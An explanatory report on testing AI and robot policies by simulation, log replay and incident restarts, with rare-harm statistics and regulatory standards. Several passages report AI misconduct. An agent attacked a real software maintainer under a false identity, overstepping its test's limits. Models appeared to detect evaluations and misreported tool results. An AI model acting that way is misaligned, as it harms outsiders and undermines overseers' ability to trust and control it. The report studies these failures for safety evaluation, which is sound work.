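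That explanation may not account for a more serious case. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that deliberately gave agents internet access. According to the technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the worst instance, Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade a software maintainer to help its attack. UK AISI was unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

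### What simulated tests do well

The July incident is also an argument for simulation. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no resulting harm, but the test involved strangers who hadn't agreed to it. With an emulated website and a simulated maintainer, researchers could have observed the same attempt without involving outsiders.

Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it that actions outside normal operations were prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories. Because both runs used the same scenarios, differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. The warning might have worked partly by making the agent suspect it was being tested, so how much it would help in real use is less certain.

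Researchers can also create rare situations, such as a permit file missing only its fire inspection, and repeat them with small changes. These runs can reveal how an agent fails, but they can't show how often such a file would occur in practice.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each area. For tools, a developer can rerun the steps that led to a failure in emulation in an isolated copy of the real system. If the agent deletes the wrong files there too, the fault is real even if the emulator was inaccurate.

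## What does replaying recorded runs show about a new policy?

Recordings of real customers and real traffic show how people responded to whoever they were dealing with at the time, which may differ from how they would respond to a new policy. Recordings do avoid some faults of simulators, such as a simulated customer who may be too polite or an emulated order system that may lose track of its own records.

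Suppose a log contains a conversation between a customer and an old refund agent. A tester gives a new agent the customer's first message. If the new agent responds as the old one did, the customer's second message is still a fair sample of what would come next. But at the third turn, the new agent refuses a refund that the old agent granted. In the next recorded message, the customer thanks the agent for the refund, so the rest of the log no longer shows how the customer would respond to the new agent.

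Write $h_t$ for the history so far, $a_t$ for the recorded action and $a'_t$ for the new policy's action. The record contains a draw from the first of these distributions, but the test needs the second:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a'_t)$$

Recorded outcomes are sure to apply to the new policy only when it would have taken the same action as the recorded one. If the two policies agree 90% of the time at each step, only 12% of 20-step records stay valid to the end. Importance sampling deals with this by giving little or no weight to records that depart from the new policy.

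To use the other 88%, a tester can most simply stop at the new policy's first action and score that action alone. This requires no prediction of the response but misses any harm that takes several steps. The tester can also continue from the recorded point in a simulator, in which case the start is real but the rest is only as accurate as the simulator. If the environment is software, the tester may be able to save its complete state and restart it, which gives real responses to the new actions. This works for a code repository on an isolated computer, but not for a patient, a busy junction or a stranger's inbox, because nobody can restore those to an earlier state.

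### Traffic that doesn't react

Developers of driverless cars have huge logs of real traffic. An easy way to use them is to let the new policy drive the recorded car while all other road users follow their recorded paths, which means they don't respond to what the car does.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new policy detects a child near the kerb and slows to 10. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the test car about four seconds later. An attentive driver would have braked, so the collision is an artefact of the replay, and counting it against the policy penalises caution. But a tester can't ignore all rear-end collisions, because a policy that brakes hard for no reason can cause them on real roads too.

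Replayed traffic can also hide a collision. Suppose the human driver in the recording signalled well before changing lanes, and a van braked to make room. If the new policy changes lanes without signalling, the replayed van still brakes, whereas a real driver would have had no warning and might not brake in time.

Open-loop scoring avoids these problems by never letting the policy move the car. At each moment, the policy proposes a path and the tester measures its distance from the human's path. The next test starts from the human's recorded position, so errors never build up. A policy that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second looks nearly perfect by this measure, but after 15 seconds of driving it would be a metre and a half off course.

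In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a public benchmark made from recorded city driving. A learned planner that predicted the human driver's path scored about 86 out of 100 in the open loop, but about 50 in the closed loop, where it drove the car among replayed traffic. Their own rule-based planner, which tried a few simple manoeuvres along the lane and picked the best, scored about 42 in the open loop and 93 in the closed loop. The open-loop scores ranked the two planners in the wrong order, so they would not have supported even a claim about which planner drove better.

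The benchmark also has a version in which simulated cars adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. The human's recorded driving, played back unchanged, scored about 94 among replayed traffic and 80 among the simulated cars. The 14-point drop therefore came from the simulated cars, which did not behave like the drivers they replaced.

In 2025, Wei Cao and colleagues proposed a compromise between replaying recorded runs and running a full simulation. They prepared synthetic camera views from positions near the recorded path, which let a tester check whether a policy recovers from small errors. Their scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation results, compared with about 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. This comparison was with simulation, so it is not direct evidence of how a policy performs on real roads.

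Simulated road users fitted to logs can react more naturally, but their reactions still have to be checked for accuracy. In a public contest that the driverless-car company Waymo started in 2023, each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. An entry scores higher if its versions make the real continuation more probable, based on features such as speeds, distances and collisions. This is a good test of ordinary traffic. But the people in the log were reacting to the drivers around them, so an entry could score well and still be wrong about how people would react to a policy that cuts in more sharply than anyone in the log.

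Waymo also used replay to study real crashes, reporting in 2021 on 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Its researchers reconstructed each crash and put Waymo's policy in the place of one of the drivers. In 52 simulations, the policy replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and no crash followed. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle struck Waymo's vehicle from behind.

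The 39 simulations are more informative than the 52. A driver who runs a red light at speed usually isn't responding to the car they are about to hit, so it is reasonable to replay that driver unchanged for the last few seconds. The 52 are easier, since many such crashes would not have happened if the first driver had obeyed the law.

If the reconstructions were accurate, Waymo could reasonably claim that its policy would have prevented most of these crashes. The study can't support a claim about how often the policy would crash, because it includes only cases in which human drivers crashed. A policy could pass all 72 and still drive dangerously in ways that no human does.

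### A new model in old conversations

OpenAI's replay test ends with the new model's first reply in an old conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the test's forecasts with what happened after release.

They sampled recent ChatGPT conversations at random, with identifying details removed, and had another model check the new model's answers to them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same checker examined the new model's real answers. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised the forecasts after release but before looking at the real results. The table gives some of these forecasts as cases per 100,000 answers.

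| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The first forecast is impressive, because the rate had tripled and replay predicted it almost exactly. The last forecast was far too low. The real rate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, was 21 times the forecast.

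Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. This overstates how much the forecasts add, because misbehaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average.

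The forecasts were more useful where behaviour had changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For prohibited content, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes across the three releases, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 right. This is decent evidence that replay can support claims that a new model is better or worse in some respect. An upper limit on the rate is harder to defend, because a limit that held in every category would have had to be 21 times the forecast.

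The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service, rather than from using conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations, which would have removed most of the error if the old conversations had been the main problem. The largest errors remained. Without the differences in setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the software it used to generate the replies was the cause, and has since changed it.

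This is encouraging, but it covers only successive versions of similar models. People ask a more capable model for different things, especially when it comes with new tools, and old conversations don't contain those requests. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work for such a model. When they replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI adds that people who agreed to share their chats may not be typical of those who use a model for sensitive matters.

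Each conversation also contains the old model's replies. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly more at every turn, and they come to depend on it. Replay would show one flattering reply after nine ordinary ones, but not the conversation that ten flattering replies would have produced. This might be partly why the observed rate of encouraging emotional dependence was three times the forecast, though the faulty setup could also explain it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

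Replay is harder for agents that use tools, because one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the record has no results for calls that the old model didn't make. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the missing results for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past calls and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these extra resources and 49.5% of the time with them. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

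A convincing result can still be wrong. The recorded run helps least when the new policy takes a very different path, which is when the tester most needs to know what would happen.

In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). This ranking holds only if the simulation affected both models about equally, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 89% of runs in UK AISI's own simulated tests, Astra reasoned that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol.

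### Restarting an incident

That investigation was mainly about the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. During the attack, the model described the people involved as simulated parts of the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the follow-up, which examined the model's role separately from the security of the test. An obvious possibility was that the model attacked because of an honest mistake.

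Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. Software for long tasks regularly replaces an agent's history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tool results. The researchers first removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was not part of the exercise and was not a permitted target. They also asked the model about the maintainer separately from the task.

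After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but after all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

This is good evidence about causes because the rest of the history stayed the same. The attack could continue without a mistaken belief about the maintainer. Facts about the maintainer made little difference, while a direct instruction made a large one.

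Other explanations are still possible. The clarifications did not remove the model's own list of next steps, which included further action against the maintainer, and its original instructions were not to give up if its first approach failed. Restarting without that list would show how much the existing plan mattered. The restart also came after the model had approached the maintainer under a false identity, so it can't show why the model originally chose such a target.

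Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and they found no equally bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. The most common bad reason was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the tool results mostly suggested the maintainer was real. This fits their explanation well, but they had no detailed information about the model's training and describe their evidence about the role of training as indirect.

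They also put nine other models in the same position. Across all ten, the models continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. Several did so even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But these models started from a plan that Mythos 5 had made, and some might never have made it themselves.

This is why restarts can't show how often such an incident would happen. The overall probability of harm is

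$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reach this point})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{reach this point}) + P(\text{harm by other routes})$$

Restarts estimate only the second factor. If a model reached such a point in one task out of 1,000 and then always attacked, every restart would end in an attack, but this route would lead to harm in only 0.1% of tasks. More restarts would make the estimate of the second factor more precise, but would not help estimate the first factor or the risk from other routes.

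Mythos 5's results vary a great deal depending on the starting point. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The second comes from a wider test by Järviniemi and colleagues, which used 100 different simulated hacking challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts.

| Where the runs began | What counted | Share of runs |
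|---|---|---|
| The original test, from the beginning | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| 100 simulated challenges, after failed attempts | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| The incident, with 16 clarifications | Continuing or preparing the attack | 25 of 25 |

The rows count different kinds of behavior, so the differences aren't due to the starting point alone. Other models show a similar contrast, though. Anthropic's Opus 5 often continued the attack when restarted from the incident, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of runs in the wider test.

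Across all the models in the original test, UK AISI found unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. These runs were attempts at a hacking challenge with some safety filters switched off, so even the first row is not a rate for ordinary use.

The wider test is better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one incident, because six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once. Its rates depend partly on the simulator. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A simulator that made accounts easier to open might well have produced a rate above 60%. Two newer Anthropic models had rates of 0.3% and zero, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the drop.

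Restarts are better suited to testing a fix for a known failure, because the tester doesn't need to know how often the failure occurs. OpenAI added new safeguards and reran a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The safeguards might do less well on failures nobody has recorded yet.

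## How rare a harm can simulated runs rule out?

A simulator can run a policy a million times, so a rare harm is less likely to be missing by luck than in a few hundred real trials. Extra runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't reduce simulator error, the difference between how often the harm occurs in the simulator and how often it occurs in reality.

### The rule of three

If a policy causes harm in a share $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

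$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. By this rule, 300 real runs without harm put an upper limit of 1% on the real rate of harm, and a million simulated runs without harm put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate in the simulator. One harm among the $n$ runs raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

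Supporting the European figure for driverless vehicles (one death per ten million hours) in this way would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need almost three and a half years.

The runs also have to be independent and typical of real use. If a robot does 300 clean runs in 30 kitchens, ten in each, and the danger depends on the kitchen, the upper limit on the rate of harm is closer to 10% than to 1%.

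The rule leaves out anything people knew before the runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge openly, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give different limits. After 300 clean runs, one common neutral assumption gives a limit of 1% and another gives 0.64%. An analyst could count a simulator's clean record as prior knowledge equivalent to, say, 2,700 real runs, which would lower the limit to 0.1%. But the analyst would have to justify that number, and the justification depends on how accurate the simulator is.

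### Adding the simulator's error

Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the real rate of harm could exceed the simulator's rate. Then $N$ clean simulated runs show only that

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{3}{N} + \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points, a million clean simulated runs put an upper bound of 2.0003% on the real rate, and 150 clean real runs would give about the same bound. The simulation lemma gives one way to calculate $\varepsilon$, but the result is usually far too large to be useful for rare harms.

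Measuring $\varepsilon$ by comparing overall rates doesn't help either. If no harm occurs in the simulator or in 300 real runs, the simulated rate could still be too low by up to 1 percentage point, which is the same limit the real runs give without a simulator.

A simulator can estimate the rate of rarer harms when people have measured their causes separately. Suppose a delivery robot hits someone only if its sensor fails while a person is close by. Bench tests show the sensor fails one minute in 10,000, and logs show a person is close by one minute in 100. A simulator can combine these figures to predict a collision one minute in a million, even if nobody has seen one. The prediction assumes the two events are unrelated. If the sensor fails only when people block its view, the real rate is 100 times higher.

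If none of 10,000 logged episodes contains a seizure, a simulator built from a table of counts gives seizures a probability of zero, so even a billion simulated episodes will contain none. But if seizures occur in 1 in 20,000 episodes on average, a log of this size has a 61% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the seizure rate is about 3 in 10,000, and it applies only to the behaviour policy. The analyst could add an imaginary seizure to the table, but the simulated rate would then depend mostly on that entry.

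### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials can correct a simulator more efficiently if each has a simulated twin with the same object, starting position and instruction. Let $Y_i$ be the real result of trial $i$ and $f_i$ its twin's result, for $n$ pairs, and let $f'_j$ be the results of $k$ further simulated runs. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \beta f_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta f'_j$$

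Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which adds the average error found in the pairs to the simulator's average. The control variates method instead uses the $\beta$ that minimizes the variance.

Suppose a robot drops the object in 12 of 100 real trials, while the simulated robot drops it in 8 of the 100 twins of those trials and in 9% of 10,000 further runs. With $\beta$ at 1, the estimated drop rate is 9% plus the 4-point difference between the real trials and their twins, or 13%. If 7 of the 100 pairs had a drop in both the real trial and its twin, the 95% margin is about 4.8 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, and we would need about 180 real trials to match the combined estimate's margin.

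Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how much the best choice of $\beta$ can help:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same trial. Even with unlimited simulated runs, a share $1-\rho^2$ of the original variance remains. The 0.989 correlation reported for RoboWorld is a different quantity, which compared the average scores of eight policies. A simulator could get every policy's average right but put the failures in the wrong scenes, in which case it would not reduce the variance.

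In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried prediction-powered inference with a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and used 60 pairs at a time.

| Policy and test | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
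| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Same policy without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

The extra simulated runs help, but only modestly. For the policy trained on a tomato, they reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which is far too wide for a claim about rare harm. The guarantee behind these intervals also assumes that the paired objects and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. In practice, the pairs used about 120 real objects, while the extra runs used 3D models from a public library, which the researchers filtered for similarity.

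The general-purpose policy did better from the three easier positions, but the simulator could not predict its remaining failures. Rare harms are likely to be hard to predict too, because they often depend on small details that a simulator gets wrong. For a rare harm, $\rho^2$ is roughly the share of real harms that also occur in the matching simulated run, multiplied by the share of simulated harms that also occur in the matching real run. If these shares are 60% and 30%, $\rho^2$ is 0.18, so even unlimited simulation would save only about 18% of the real trials.

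When no harm occurs in any pair, the method has nothing to correct. The real rate of harm can't exceed the simulator's rate plus the rate of harms the simulator misses, and 300 pairs without harm can only limit the rate of missed harms to 1%. A standard formula would make the margin of error too small, because it would treat 300 identical results as evidence of almost no variation.

One response is to measure something more common than the harm itself. Luo and colleagues give the example of the shortest time to collision during a drive, which provides information on every trip. The analyst then has to show how near misses relate to crashes. Luo and colleagues say their method is only one part of validation, and that measuring rare extremes and testing known failures are also critical.

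The same calculation could help with AI agents if people and simulated customers did the same tasks. Luo and colleagues note that researchers have already used prediction-powered inference to evaluate language models with less human labelling.

Another way to save effort is to choose the real trials carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) allows 100 trials on a real robot and compares six ways of choosing the camera angle, table height and object position for each. Careful selection can improve an estimate of average performance, but even 100 randomly chosen trials without harm would leave an upper limit of 3% on the rate of harm. Trials that aren't chosen at random don't support that limit without a correction for how they were chosen.

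### Searching for failures

A failure in simulation is much easier to use than a record with no failures, because people can try to reproduce it in the real world. Google DeepMind's team did this with its robot, and a carmaker can do it on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. A record with no failures is evidence only about the causes of failure that the simulator covers. If the simulator contains no wet floors, for example, no number of runs will show that a robot slips on them.

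A simulator may be right about a problem even if real attempts fail to reproduce it. If a fault appears in 10% of real attempts, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all miss it.

Developers therefore search deliberately for dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them to turn up. To turn the results into a rate, they can use importance sampling again, this time reweighting conditions instead of actions. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated rate of harm over $N$ runs is

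$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{harm in run } i]$$

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000. A developer simulates 10,000 trips that all include such a child, and the car hits the child in 200 of them, or 2%. These collisions would occur on 2 of every 10 million trips overall, so ordinary simulation would take about a billion trips to produce 200 of them.

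This estimate depends on knowing how often children step out. If the figure comes from three sightings in 300,000 recorded trips, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 3 per 100,000. The collision rate could then be from 0.4 to 6 per ten million trips, and more simulation would not narrow that range. Discussing earlier work on self-driving cars, Badithela and colleagues similarly warn that errors in modelling real conditions can bias a statistical guarantee.

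The estimate also covers only one route to harm. Limiting the overall rate of harm requires estimates that cover every important route, or a separate limit on how often the omitted routes occur. The simulator must also model the moment of danger accurately, including the car's braking and how soon its sensors detect the child.

When developers can't list the dangerous conditions in advance, they can search for them in stages. If one run in 100 leads to a near miss, they save the simulator's state at each near miss and restart from there with new random events. If one in 100 of those restarts leads to a closer miss, and one in 100 restarts from the closer misses leads to a crash, the simulated crash rate is one in a million. A few thousand runs at each stage can give a rough estimate of that rate. Unlike restarting a single recorded incident, this method also estimates how often a policy reaches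 the dangerous point, but only in the simulator.

A program that searches for the worst case doesn't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows the probability $q$ with which it chose each condition. It also tends to exploit errors in the simulator, as a learning algorithm does, but it finds errors that make the policy look more dangerous than it is. Spending some time on these false alarms is reasonable if the search also finds real faults.

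### What regulators ask of a simulator

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on it. Both require stronger evidence when "model risk" is higher, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If a simulation is the only evidence that an implant won't break, it needs much stronger support than if it accompanies laboratory and animal tests.

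In a talk about the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) explains that the manufacturer first states a specific question, such as whether an implant resists fracture under the worst expected load, because "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then rates the model risk and chooses how rigorous each check should be. For laboratory tests of the model, the levels of rigor range from testing one sample to testing a statistically meaningful number. The manufacturer explains why the planned evidence should be enough, then judges whether it is enough once the results are in.

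This is a sensible way to decide how much effort to spend, but it doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$. The FDA leaves the required level of credibility to be decided case by case, and Cornish and colleagues think such guidelines are far from a procedure that someone could run on a real simulator. The 2023 guidance also covers only models based on physical or biological principles, so it could apply to the equations in a diabetes simulator but not to a neural network fitted to hospital records.

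The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) does cover machine learning. It uses the same two factors, influence and consequence, and generally rates a model's influence as high when the model is the only support for a decision. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an example from separate draft guidance, in which an AI model alone decides which trial participants go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The FDA rates both factors as high in that example. By the same reasoning, a hospital that adopted a sepsis policy based on a simulator alone would need the strongest evidence.

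The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has a comparable rule. Assessors of a simulator consider the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The manufacturer must justify the tolerated difference between simulation and reality, estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed. The authority may also run physical tests.

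The regulation requires the manufacturer to validate the simulator in enough scenarios to establish that it performs the same way in others. Testing a limited set can make this plausible but cannot prove it, so someone still has to argue that the untested scenarios involve nothing new. The regulation also lets the manufacturer validate sensor, vehicle and traffic models separately, which could miss harms that arise from how they interact.

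A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria and manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft relied on a structured safety argument rather than a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This approach can accommodate different kinds of evidence, but it leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. An amendment proposed the same month would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

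### Getting the missing evidence in stages

If simulation can't show that a harm is rare enough, the remaining evidence has to come from real use. Developers can gather it in stages, starting with the least exposure to harm.

In shadow mode, which the AI Clinician's team planned to use first, the policy makes recommendations that the treating clinicians don't see. If experts check 3,000 independent recommendations and find no obvious hazard, the rate of such hazards is probably below 0.1%. No patient faces a new risk, but the hospital has to connect the software to live records and pay for expert reviews. Like a one-step replay, shadow mode misses harm that builds up over several decisions.

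Under supervised use, the policy acts or advises while a person can stop it, so the results describe the policy and its supervisor together. If 300 patients come to no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1% with supervision. If supervisors stop 83% of harmful actions, as doctors did with unsafe advice in the AI Clinician experiment, the limit without them is about 6%. Recording every intervention helps, though nobody can be sure which of the stopped actions would have caused harm. Supervision also takes staff time, and supervisors may pay less attention after weeks without a problem.

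The rule of three works best when people can tell whether the policy caused a harm. The cause of a crushed glass is usually clear, but a patient with sepsis might have died anyway, so researchers need a randomised comparison group. With 100 patients in each group and a death rate of about 20%, the margin of error for the difference in death rates is roughly 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 20% to 22%, researchers would need about 6,500 patients in each group.

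A trial can expose a badly wrong simulator with far fewer patients than it would need to show that a policy is safe. The AI Clinician's 2018 score implied a death rate of about 8%. If that rate were correct for the patients in a trial, the chance of 20 or more deaths among 100 patients treated under the policy would be less than one in 1,000. A trial with that many deaths would therefore refute the forecast.

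Collecting real evidence about rare harm also puts people at risk. Ruling out a harm rate above $r$ takes about $3/r$ uses without harm, and if the true rate is exactly $r$, that many uses will cause about three harms on average. Developers can reduce the number of harms by starting small and stopping at the first serious one, but this works poorly if injuries appear months later. If the new policy is better, going slowly also leaves everyone still waiting for it with the worse treatment.

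Testing can continue after approval. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report every year on whether performance on the road is consistent with the safety they assessed before sale. Years of driving without harm can support a limit on the harm rate that no simulator could. But a software update may change the policy, and the hours driven before it then count as evidence for the new version only if the manufacturer can show that the update didn't add a new danger.
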